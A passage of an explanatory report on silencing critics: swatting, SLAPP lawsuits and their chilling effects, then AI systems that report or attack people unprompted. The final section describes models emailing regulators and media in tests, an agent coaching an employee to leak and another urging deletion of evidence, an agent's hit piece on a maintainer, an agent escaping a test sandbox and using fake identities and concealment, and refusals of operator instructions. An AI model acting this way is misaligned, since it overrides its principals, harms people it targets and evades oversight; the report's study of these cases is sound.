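| Could not say | 60 |

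If each respondent worked at a different emergency centre, those centres handled at least 1,821 incidents between them. But some respondents may have been colleagues who reported the same calls. The alliance's report sometimes treats the answers as coming from centres, while APCO International's *Understanding the Growing Threat of Swatting* describes them as coming from 766 professionals. People whose centres had dealt with swatting were also more likely to answer the survey, so the results do not show that five-sixths of all centres receive such calls.

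Other problems make the count too low. Agencies have no common definition of swatting, and many file it under headings such as false alarms or misuse of an emergency line. Most respondents said they pass incidents to local investigators, but only 152 said they notify the FBI. If one caller targets five neighbouring counties, the calls may therefore appear to come from five different people.

### Synthetic voices

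Swatters were using computer-generated voices by 2023. That year, the news site Motherboard traced dozens of calls to an account called Torswats, which reporters later linked to Filion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* records that Torswats sold swatting calls and posted recordings of them. TechSpot's *A Telegram channel may be offering swatting-as-a-service* reports that the voice answered dispatchers' questions almost in real time, but that it was unclear whether generative AI produced it.

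The survey contains the most recent national evidence. The Public Safety Threat Alliance reports 262 instances in which dispatchers said they had encountered AI-generated voices. Its figures for other techniques count respondents, so this one probably does too, which would mean about a third of respondents had encountered such a voice. The alliance also describes a March 2026 call that used an AI-generated voice to demand $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threaten to set off a bomb.

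Dispatchers identified these voices by a robotic tone, flat delivery or strange phrasing. That is weak evidence, because a nervous teenager reading from a script can also sound flat. Dispatchers will also miss synthetic voices that sound natural, and will probably miss more as the technology improves. Reports of synthetic voices could then fall even if callers were using AI more often.

Two local reports have the same limitation, because neither mentions a technical analysis of the recording. In the Mount Vernon News' *Knox 911 also took suspected computer-generated call about East Knox threat*, an Ohio emergency director said that suspected computer-generated callers respond late and that "sometimes the answers don't match the questions". The News Letter Journal reported that a robotic voice left a bomb threat on a Wyoming high school's voicemail and that police swept the building.

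James Turgal, a former FBI agent who works for a security company, told Fox News that AI had helped to drive an increase in swatting. It may have, but if the estimates for 2011 and 2019 are roughly right, incidents had more than doubled before convincing synthetic voices were widely available, and Barriss needed only his own voice. Software could matter more by letting one person hold many conversations at once. None of these reports suggests that an AI system chose a target.

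Fabricated evidence can also be easier to disprove than a phone call. In April 2026, police in Florida arrested a man who they said had used an AI-generated video to report a crime near a deputy's patrol car. Surveillance footage showed that nothing had happened, according to *Fla. Man Arrested for Using AI Video to Fake Crime Involving Deputy* (2026). The deputies had time to look for that footage, but a dispatcher who hears gunfire during a call doesn't have time to look for any.

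### What reduces the harm

After Finch's death, members of Seattle's live-streaming community approached Sean Whitcomb, who ran public affairs for the city's police. He created the first anti-swatting registry. People who fear a hoax call can register their address, and dispatchers then warn the officers they send there that the call may be a hoax. Police still respond, so people at a registered address still get help in a real emergency.

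A registry could help a journalist who has already received threats, but it would not have helped Finch, who had no reason to expect a hoax. A leak could also give registrants' addresses to the people they fear. There seems to be little good evidence of how much registries reduce harm.

Dispatchers can also call back, ask for details that a real witness would know, or phone someone at the scene. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that dispatchers agree on contacts in advance with schools and large employers. This should work well for a university with a staffed security office. A private home has no such office, and a resident who does not answer the phone may be asleep or a hostage. An honest caller can also look suspicious because, as Chaffin points out, many people keep mobile numbers from states they left years ago.

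Many dispatch centres have no written procedure for swatting and offer little training in it. Survey respondents whose centres train for it said they felt more confident about recognising suspicious calls, but the survey did not test whether they were better at it. A confident dispatcher who dismisses a real shooting could do more damage than an unsure one. Training is therefore safest if it teaches dispatchers to pass on their doubts and officers to act on them.

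Sharing information helps most when hoaxes come in waves. During the university calls, analysts at the Center for Internet Security saw some of the calls as they happened and warned police. The center says its warnings also let an entertainment company avoid evacuating its venues. It charges for membership of the service that issued the warnings, so it has an interest in reporting successes. But a dispatcher who knows that three other campuses have just received the same story does have reason to think it less likely to be true. Sharing information helps less when a caller targets a single critic.

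#### Federal law

The United States has no federal law specifically against swatting, so prosecutors use others. Filion pleaded guilty to making interstate threats, and the charges against Barriss included cyberstalking and spreading false information. Two companion bills, introduced in January 2025, would make it a crime to intentionally give false information about a crime or a threat to safety if the information could reasonably be expected to cause an emergency response. By June 2026 the Senate bill had not moved since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, according to Congress Docket's *Preserving Safe Communities by Ending Swatting Act of 2025* (2025). Congress Docket also listed the House bill as still in committee. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

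A specific offence would make it simpler to charge callers, but police have to find them first, which can be quick or take years. In September 2026, detectives in Arizona arrested a teenager over two calls made in Louisiana the month before, according to KGUN 9's *Cochise County teen in custody, suspected of swatting calls in Louisiana* (2026). The FBI alerted Welsh police to Dare in 2019, seven years before he was sentenced. Many of the known callers were teenagers, who may not think much about prison, so a better chance of getting caught would probably deter them more than a longer sentence.

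## What happens to the targets and to those who watch

Lawsuits, investigations and hoax calls are expensive and frightening for their targets, but they do not always silence them. A target may lose or give in, and her article disappears. She may win but be too exhausted to do much more reporting. Or she may carry on while onlookers decide to write about something else. A deleted article is fairly easy to detect, but an exhausted winner is recorded as a success, and onlookers who change the subject are not recorded.

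### Losing, wearing out and looking on

US judges fully or partly dismissed 49% of the 500 cases that First Amendment Watch found for 2024, and 66% of the 69 that involved the media, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (2025). In a German survey, almost half of the defendants won outright (Council of Europe's *Study on SLAPPs in Germany*). Defendants in Pring and Canan's research won more often, but that figure covered only finished cases, and an American defendant whose early motion fails may still win later.

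A case can exhaust its target whatever the verdict. Nestor Nga Etoga, a journalist in Cameroon, reported on possible labour and human rights violations by a timber company, which sued him for defamation and false news. He made nearly 100 court appearances in about five years and had little time left for investigations, according to GIJN's *SLAPP Fight*. Even in California, which has a strong anti-SLAPP law, a years-long libel suit nearly bankrupted the Center for Investigative Reporting, its general counsel told Columbia Journalism Review.

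Onlookers may be easier to silence than the target. *Agenda-Cutting durch SLAPPs?* (Krüger, Beuthner and Endt, 2024) summarises research on two kinds of letter that German law firms send to newsrooms. Letters to reporters who are still investigating usually get them to soften some wording, but rarely stop the story. Letters warning other outlets not to repeat a published story often succeed. This makes sense because an outlet that has spent months on a story has more reason to fight for it than one that was only going to repeat it.

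### What surveys find

The Foreign Policy Centre's *Unsafe for Scrutiny* surveyed 63 investigative journalists in 41 countries in the autumn of 2020. Of these, 71% had experienced threats or harassment while investigating financial crime and corruption, and 73% of that group (about 33 people, or roughly half the sample) had received legal threats over something they had published. Apart from the journalists' own countries, the UK was the most common source of legal threats.

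Many of the respondents belonged to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which shared the survey with its members (ICIJ's *Threats, violence, trolling and frivolous lawsuits used to silence journalists* (2020)). They write about rich people with lawyers, so their answers are a poor guide to the experience of reporters in general. Broader samples tend to give lower figures. Index on Censorship reports that 17% of 1,130 UK journalists surveyed had faced legal action because of their work. In Switzerland, Wyss surveyed 142 people in senior media jobs and found that few chief editors had dealt with a SLAPP (*Juristische Klatschen für Medienschaffende* (2024)).

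The wording of the survey question matters too. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Weaponising the Law* drew on a survey of 493 journalists from the foundation's alumni network. Nearly half said they or their organisation faced legal threats, according to WAN-IFRA, a publishers' association. A reporter at a large newspaper could truthfully say yes without having been threatened herself.

These surveys mostly measure how many journalists face legal trouble, not how many fall silent. Egidy's German survey for *Einschüchterung ist das Ziel* (2025) drew 227 complete responses, 116 of them from people who had experienced attempts to intimidate them over their public activities. She asked this group directly whether the experience had deterred them, made them drop the subject or led them to give up speaking publicly. According to the study's foreword, a third of respondents were deterred from taking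 part in public debate again. Only the 116 were asked, so that is probably about 39 people.

Media Defence, which supports journalists facing legal action, surveys people whose cases have recently ended. In its *2024 Journalist Impact Survey*, 80% of respondents expected more legal action, but only 24 people responded. For the next survey, Media Defence (2026) heard from 23 people and did not approach some others because contacting them or their lawyers was too dangerous. The results therefore leave out some of the people in most danger, as well as everyone who never found a lawyer.

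Journalists also drop subjects for reasons other than intimidation. In ECPMF's *Strapazierter Journalismus 2026* (2026), a survey of journalists in Germany, 37.5% said they had avoided topics because their workload had grown, not because they feared hostility. If a reporter stops covering a company a year after its lawyers wrote to her, the letter may not be the reason.

### Why the numbers can be too high or too low

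Journalists seem reluctant to admit that a lawsuit has frightened them. Krüger and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Voakes, who interviewed 42 journalists who had been sued for invasion of privacy. On average, the journalists rated the effect on their work at 4.6 on a scale from one to ten. Many said they had become more careful, but only about one in ten reported a chilling effect. Voakes thought admitting to one would have gone against their professional norms.

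For a 2023 study that Krüger and colleagues also discuss, Kerševan and Poler interviewed 18 journalists in Slovenia. Nine had faced more than 60 suits in total, and the other nine worked in the same newsrooms. Both groups tended to deny that the suits had affected their own work, but thought they had affected younger colleagues, freelancers and people at smaller outlets. Either these journalists were hiding their own fear or they were exaggerating other people's, so a survey like this could understate the effect on the people who answer it and overstate the effect on everyone else.

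Campaign groups' case lists, such as CASE's, can also count too many cases or too few, and Egidy points out that some defendants may not notice that a claim is abusive. First Amendment Watch includes only cases in which a judge cites an anti-SLAPP law, so its list leaves out cases from states that have no such law. One missing case nearly bankrupted a small Wisconsin newspaper, which had reported that a local businessman used an anti-gay slur at a county board meeting.

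Even a complete list of lawsuits would be a poor measure of how many people are afraid to criticise. If everyone in a town were too scared to criticise the local developer, he would have nobody to sue. A rise in lawsuits can mean that critics are in more danger, or that more of them are speaking up.

### Before and after a change in the law

Economists have used anti-SLAPP laws to study whether the fear of lawsuits keeps people quiet, without asking them. American states passed these laws at different times, so researchers can compare how criticism changed for companies based in a state that had just passed one and for companies elsewhere. If fear had been keeping people quiet, criticism should increase after the law.

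Anti-SLAPP laws do seem to lead to more public criticism of companies. *When Speaking Freely Pays* (Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, 2026) studied listed American companies from 1987 to 2023. After a state passed an anti-SLAPP law, companies based there got more negative news coverage and worse ratings on Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk* (Chen and Li) also found more negative media coverage. *Freedom of expression protection and corporate concealment of bad news* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies published more bad news about themselves and were less likely to commit accounting fraud.

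Guernsey and colleagues' main finding is that investors then accepted a lower return for holding these companies' shares. The average fell by 0.455 percentage points, from about 6.6%. Investors may have worried less about hidden problems once critics could speak more freely.

This is better evidence about onlookers than any of the surveys, because it measures what people published, and few of the employees who wrote reviews can have been sued. Two studies suggest that the companies were not simply behaving worse. *Silencing Pollution* (Chen, Ke and Kuang, 2026) found that companies' toxic emissions fell after the laws passed, and *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos) found that injuries fell at workplaces in these states compared with the same companies' workplaces elsewhere.

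The studies are not independent, though, because they all rely on the same state laws. Anything else that changed in those states at the same time could have biased all their results. Guernsey and colleagues found no link between the timing of the laws and states' politics or economic conditions, which makes this less likely. They also acknowledge that some of the extra criticism may be false or misleading.

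Schaufele used a similar method in 35 Canadian municipalities and found that after provinces passed anti-SLAPP laws, construction investment fell by $60 million or $80 million a month (his paper gives both figures), and builders started 120 fewer single-family homes a month. More apartments made up for part of the decline. If he is right, developers had been getting something valuable from the power to sue, most likely quieter opponents. But developers were involved in only five of the 52 anti-SLAPP motions that Ontario's courts considered between 2016 and 2021, which seems too few to explain such a large effect. Threats that never reached a court may account for most of it, or something else may have been slowing construction.

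*Regulation of Speech and Media Coverage of Corruption* (Stanig, 2015) found that local newspapers in Mexico gave corruption significantly less attention in states with harsher defamation laws. The study compares different states, which is weaker evidence than a change over time in the same state.

### When suing backfires

In 1990 McDonald's sued five members of London Greenpeace, a small activist group unconnected with the international organisation, over a leaflet attacking the company. Three of them apologised. Helen Steel and David Morris refused, and because they could not get legal aid, they mostly defended themselves. The case, known as McLibel, lasted nearly ten years. In June 1997 a judge found some of the leaflet's claims libellous and others true, and awarded McDonald's £60,000, which an appeal court later reduced to £40,000.

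By then the leaflet had reached far more people than the group could have handed it to. Television channels in about ten countries bought a documentary about the case. McDonald's had won damages, but the case also brought it years of terrible publicity. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the UK had violated Steel and Morris's rights to a fair trial and to free expression.

But even here, three of the five targets gave in. If Steel and Morris had done the same, the threat would have succeeded and hardly anyone would remember the leaflet. Their defence also took up a large part of their lives.

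People usually call this kind of publicity the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer whose pictures of the California coast included her house. The picture had six downloads before the suit, two of them by her lawyers. In the following month, more than 420,000 people visited the website. This is unusually good data, but it comes from one case that became famous because the suit backfired, so it does not show how often lawsuits have this result.

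Glassdoor, which has an obvious interest in saying so, says that companies that go to court over bad reviews, such as the toymaker Zuru, may draw far more attention to the reviews (*Fighting for our users' anonymous free speech rights*). Sockin (2022) reports that more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote reviews, mostly without success. He also quotes advice to companies that a strong letter reminding an employee of a confidentiality agreement may be enough to get a review removed. People outside the company are unlikely to hear about such a letter.

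Legal pressure can also draw attention to a subject while frightening people who write about it. The Hohenzollerns, the family of Germany's last emperor, want compensation for property they lost after the Second World War. Their claim depends partly on how much the former crown prince helped the Nazis, and they have taken legal action against many journalists and historians who wrote about the dispute. Krüger and colleagues interviewed five journalists and five historians. The family did not stop the reporting, and its lawsuits even stimulated historical research. But some of the journalists wrote more defensively or avoided the subject, and historians appeared less often in the mainstream media. Two interviewees openly described censoring themselves. Most of the people the researchers approached did not agree to talk, perhaps because they feared more legal trouble, so the real effect may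 have been larger.

### What seems to decide the outcome

Money helps a target to hold out. The median cost of defending a SLAPP in the United States is about $39,000, by an estimate that Guernsey and colleagues cite. A large publisher can afford that, but many freelancers cannot. When the retailer Sharper Image sued the publisher of Consumer Reports over a bad review of an air purifier, the publisher won under California's anti-SLAPP law and recovered $525,000 in legal fees. People with very little money can also hold out, as Steel and Morris did, partly because they have less to lose.

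Allies also matter. The historians in the Hohenzollern dispute organised and published information about the lawsuits together, while the journalists apparently did nothing similar. In Mexico, local newspapers were more likely to stay critical under harsh defamation laws if they had independent courts and a strong political opposition on their side.

A case also has to interest people who have no stake in it. A hamburger chain suing two activists makes a good story, unlike a developer's fifth letter to a residents' association. In Forbidden Stories' *Exclusive Global Survey* of more than 200 threatened journalists, respondents thought their attackers feared international investigations much more than statements by campaign groups or legal action. The survey records only opinions, and Forbidden Stories organises such investigations, but the result fits the cases in which suing backfired.

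Publicity can hurt an instigator only if people can identify them. McDonald's had to put its name on the lawsuit, but Peter Thiel paid for lawsuits against Gawker for years before the public knew, and a swatter or an anonymous complainant may never be found. When the instigator is hidden, the target can still tell people what happened to her, but she cannot direct their anger at anyone. Publicity is therefore probably a better defence against lawsuits than against anonymous complaints and hoax calls.

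### What a careful study would need

To study silence well, researchers would have to start with legal threats rather than lawsuits, and find the threats before anyone knew the outcome. Media insurers and newsroom lawyers keep records of the letters they receive, and some might share them in confidence. Researchers could then compare outlets that received a letter about a company with similar outlets that covered the same company but received no letter. Because journalists' own accounts are unreliable, researchers would need to count what each outlet published before and after the letter, and check whether the wording became more cautious.

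*Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) is a useful model, although it concerns a state's law rather than private lawsuits. It compares Hong Kong Twitter users with other groups of users on how often they deleted posts or accounts before and after the 2020 national security law. Canan and Pring's survey in the late 1980s is also useful because, unlike most newer surveys, it included people who had spoken out in the same disputes without being sued.

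Researchers cannot ethically threaten journalists at random, but they could study a legal defence fund that has more eligible applicants than money. The fund could choose among some of them by lottery, and researchers could see whether those who got help published more than those who didn't. This would measure the effect of legal help rather than the effect of the threat. The fund would have to exempt anyone in immediate danger from the lottery.

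Researchers would also have to check whether the dropped stories were true, because the public loses nothing when a legal letter silences a newspaper that would have repeated a falsehood.

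## AI systems that have reported or attacked people on their own

In every case described so far, a person decided whom to accuse, even if software supplied the voice. Since 2025, AI developers and outside researchers have recorded AI systems making accusations that nobody asked for. Most did so in simulations, but a few have contacted real institutions or attacked real people.

### Tests in which models contacted the authorities

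The best-known early example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes the company's tests of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave the model a job in a simulated pharmaceutical company, with access to files and email. While answering a simple question from a simulated user, the model found documents in which executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial and report three deaths as unrelated to the drug. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal inspector general, with copies to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica.

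The model's system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives an AI model, had told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with normal procedures. Subtler prompts led to similar but milder actions. Anthropic also searched 414 test transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Opus 4 and 36 to 45 for each of three other Claude models. These figures are a poor guide to how often a model would report someone, because they cover many other kinds of action and many of the tests were designed to provoke trouble. Anthropic thought reporting like this might be right in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

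Within days, the software developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench to see whether other companies' models would do the same. The model acts as an internal auditing tool at an invented healthcare company and reads documents about concealed deaths in a drug trial. It can use either email or a command line, and its prompt is either mild or bold, with the bold version repeating the wording of Anthropic's test. Browne counted only attempts to contact a government agency or the media, not emails to the company's own lawyers.

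Willison (2025) reports in *How often do LLMs snitch?* that models given the bold prompt and email contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4 was one of four models that contacted the government in every run, and it contacted the media in 80%. OpenAI's o4-mini contacted the government in just over a quarter of runs. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, was tested later and contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 90%, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*.

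Willison, a programmer who repeated the test on three models, calls it "a fun exercise in play-acting" and thinks the models just did what the bold prompt told them to do. That explains much of their behavior, but a manager could easily write such a prompt without expecting the model to email the FDA. An agency would also have to check a tip like this, because the models reported different death counts from the same four documents. Opus 4 told the FDA of at least 12 deaths, while o4-mini told the company's own lawyers of seven.

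A model's response can also vary from run to run. *Why did my model do that* describes a 2026 test in which a model had to improve an email to investors for a company in Myanmar. The files showed that the company's main client used the product to watch and target the population. Sometimes the model added a warning for the investors, sometimes it refused the task, and sometimes it just improved the email.

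Anthropic still saw unprompted reporting in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, but only when the model was working inside an organisation that was deliberately concealing serious harm. The company called the reporting unintended in the model's system card, as quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*. It advised customers not to combine powerful tools with access to information that might look like evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

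By September 2026 Anthropic was running about 4,100 test sessions on each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the new model and found no overtly malicious actions. It also warned that its tests cover very long tasks and languages other than English less well. The test scenarios have changed so much since 2025 that the system cards cannot show whether unprompted reporting has become rarer.

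### Anthropic's simulated workplaces

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six companies in simulated workplaces where something was going wrong, with another AI model playing the human colleagues. In one scenario, a startup founder tried to use an AI agent on his laptop to hide from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him in some runs and refused in one. In another, it sent the investors his misleading figures, then found stronger evidence of fraud. It alerted the company's lawyer and, although the founder had told it to stop, warned investors not to rely on the figures.

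In a second scenario, an AI company was about to publish a misleading safety result. The agent could find the evidence and raise it with managers, but the company's leaders would then tell it to drop the matter. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

| Runs with outside disclosure, out of 20 | Models |
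|---|---|
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 |
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 |

In total, the models made nine disclosures in 260 runs. The samples are too small to rank the models. A model with no disclosures in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%, and Opus 4.7's true rate could be from about 5% to 36%.

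#### The colleague who posted the question

In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Claude Opus 4.5 worked under the name Atlas on a fictional team at Anthropic. The company was about to announce that its new model could withstand many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of an AI giving harmful answers. According to the announcement, the model held out against 150 examples, but Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed with 15 examples.

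Atlas raised this with the head of evaluations, the team leader and finally the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted their decision. Then the company released the model, the head of evaluations resigned and the old test files disappeared. Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. Atlas could read a channel shared by several AI companies but could not post there.

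That left Jenny, a junior researcher who shared Atlas's concern but was afraid of losing her job. Atlas told her that a human could forward its documentation or post in the shared channel, and gave her a link to files she would not have found on her own. It told her that researchers at other companies were praising the misleading result. It warned her about the risks and wrote, "I won't ask you to sacrifice your career," but promised her every document it had if she decided to act. When she asked for help with the wording, it drafted a post that would look like an ordinary question about methods. Jenny posted it, and researchers elsewhere asked Anthropic to run the test again.

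Jenny had become a human proxy, taking a step that Atlas could not take itself. None of the simulated colleagues had suggested going outside the company, because the researchers had told the AI playing them never to hint at it. But the setup made the idea easy to come up with, since Atlas could see an audit team and a channel that it could not contact, and its prompt told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Jenny also approached Atlas several times on her own initiative.

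The table would not count a run like this one, because a human made the disclosure. The researchers say they cannot reliably detect such coaching automatically, since it consists of many steps that each look reasonable. Opus 4.5's score of zero also partly reflects changes to the scenario. The model disclosed information more often in earlier versions, where the human intermediary was more active.

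In one run, Opus 4.7 refused to give Jenny a record of what it had seen, saying this would mean using her to keep alive a matter it had agreed to drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed internal data to a journalist and told Jenny to delete their conversation.

#### How much the simulations can show

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as estimates of what happens in real offices. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so a model with a low score may still fail in a scenario they did not try. They also chose main examples in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In related work, when researchers suppressed an older Claude model's internal signs of recognising a test, its rate of blackmail in one scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

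The simulations could overstate the problem because they are unusually provocative, or understate it because models may behave better when they recognise a test. They are still good evidence that several companies' models can report or attack people without being asked. If businesses give millions of agents access to their email, even very rare behaviour will sometimes occur.

### Agents that acted against real people

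In nearly all of these tests, the model had found what looked like strong evidence of wrongdoing. Acting on such evidence is very different from singling out critics. A model that emails the FDA about hidden deaths might take no action against a journalist who criticises its developer. There have been fewer incidents outside tests, and evidence of wrongdoing played little part in them.

#### MJ Rathbun

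In February 2026, an AI agent with the username MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking his character and motives. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

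The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". They said they had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and had supervised it very little. When it told them about other people's comments, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported negative reactions, they told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for six days after the post.

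The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permission to act on a computer. The operator switched between models from several companies, so none of the companies could see everything it did. The file that defined its personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and one of its few firm rules was "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model misbehave.

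Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it. The agent's rejected code, its attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and it wrote long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator has a reason to play down their role, and no full activity logs are public. If the agent did act without direction, this is the clearest real case of an AI system attacking someone for obstructing it, though it did so in public rather than through a court or regulator.

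#### Invented identities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has better records of a case from its own tests. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Models had been trying to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network, and one agent had gone from there onto the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

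AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI ran the tests under unusual conditions. It gave the agents open internet access, switched off some of the safety filters found in the public versions, and did not tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. But some agents broke out of those limits even with the right instructions, and AISI cannot tell when they were treating the outside world as part of the test. The maintainer was only an obstacle to the task, which suggests that an AI system can pressure somebody without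 having a grudge. Fake identities could also make one accuser look like several.

#### Accusations without a crime

Two other incidents involved complaints to law enforcement without real evidence. Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangerous behaviour, described one on the American television programme 60 Minutes in November 2025. The company was preparing an AI agent, Claudius, to run a small shop in its office. In a simulation before the shop opened, Claudius made no sales for ten days and closed the business. It then noticed that a $2 fee was still leaving its account and drafted an urgent email to the FBI's cyber crimes division reporting the fee as theft. When the simulation's administrators told it to keep working, it refused, saying this was now a matter for law enforcement. The FBI never received the email.

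The second complaint did reach a police website. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the site gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

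Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

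The tip named nobody and probably did little damage. But the model made a false statement to police through an ordinary channel, when there was no crime to report and no enemy to punish. Spam filters may not stop such tips, because agencies that rely on outsiders for information cannot safely discard every odd message.

### When companies report their users

People can also get in trouble with the police over what they tell an AI system, through a process the developers have approved. Automated tools flag conversations that seem dangerous, and the company's staff, rather than the model, decide whether to close the account and whether to contact the police.

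In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, over conversations involving violence. Staff discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided there was no credible or imminent plan to hurt anyone. It closed the account and did not contact the police. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school.

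OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would now consider a referral to police even if a user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and, because Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, to get better at detecting banned users who return.

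Anthropic has made referrals too. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks and criticises the company for publishing no threshold for either. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

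A company should be able to report a credible threat against its own staff. But it is then the alleged victim, judges whether the threat is serious, and holds the evidence. A published threshold for reporting would let outsiders check whether the company treats threats against its executives like threats against anyone else. It would also help novelists, and people with disturbing thoughts they will never act on, know what they can safely discuss.

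Under the looser criteria it adopted after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI will report some dangerous people whom it would have missed before, but it will also send police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Nobody can judge whether OpenAI has struck the right balance without knowing how many people it refers and what the police find, so companies should publish both.

### Should an AI ever report wrongdoing?

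OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to report people to outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behavior, forbids them from pursuing extra goals such as "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing as an example. If a user wants help with something illegal, the model should refuse.

Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should act, and why, in Claude's constitution. The constitution accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be justified once a model has tried everything else. For now, though, it tells Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out, because the model's judgement is not good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can use a reporting channel if someone with the authority to approve it has done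 so.

Atlas's case is harder to judge than these rules suggest. Lynch and colleagues point out that Anthropic also counts hiding important risks from the public as an illegitimate use of power, which Claude can refuse to assist. But refusing to help with a cover-up is much less drastic than steering a frightened employee into exposing it. Under the constitution, Claude should choose the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue.

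*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems, at least those inside AI companies, should have an approved internal channel for reporting misconduct. As AI systems take over more of the research there, employees may no longer see enough of the details to notice theft, sabotage or a broken safety rule, but the AI systems will. Human whistleblowers also risk their careers. An AI system could report a problem to the person it is working for, but that person may be responsible for it. The systems would be trained to investigate before using the channel. If someone had removed three safety tests, for example, the system would first check whether better ones had replaced them.

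The post concedes several risks. AI systems may lack context and flood reviewers with false alarms. Employees may stop trusting one another, and someone with a grudge could plant evidence against a colleague. A system might also need a private workspace to keep a suspect from noticing, and a misaligned AI with something to hide would find that workspace useful. The post leaves open what a system should do if the internal channel is compromised. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) describes a hotline that extends the idea to AI agents informing on each other.

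Models could avoid many of these risks by refusing to help, but they do not refuse reliably. In the scenario about the startup founder, Lynch and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 altered company records in ways that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. Training models to stop helping seems a safer first step than training them to accuse people, because a mistaken accusation can get someone fired, which is worse than the time wasted by a mistaken refusal. However, a refusal does not warn the investors, and the founder can still alter the records himself.

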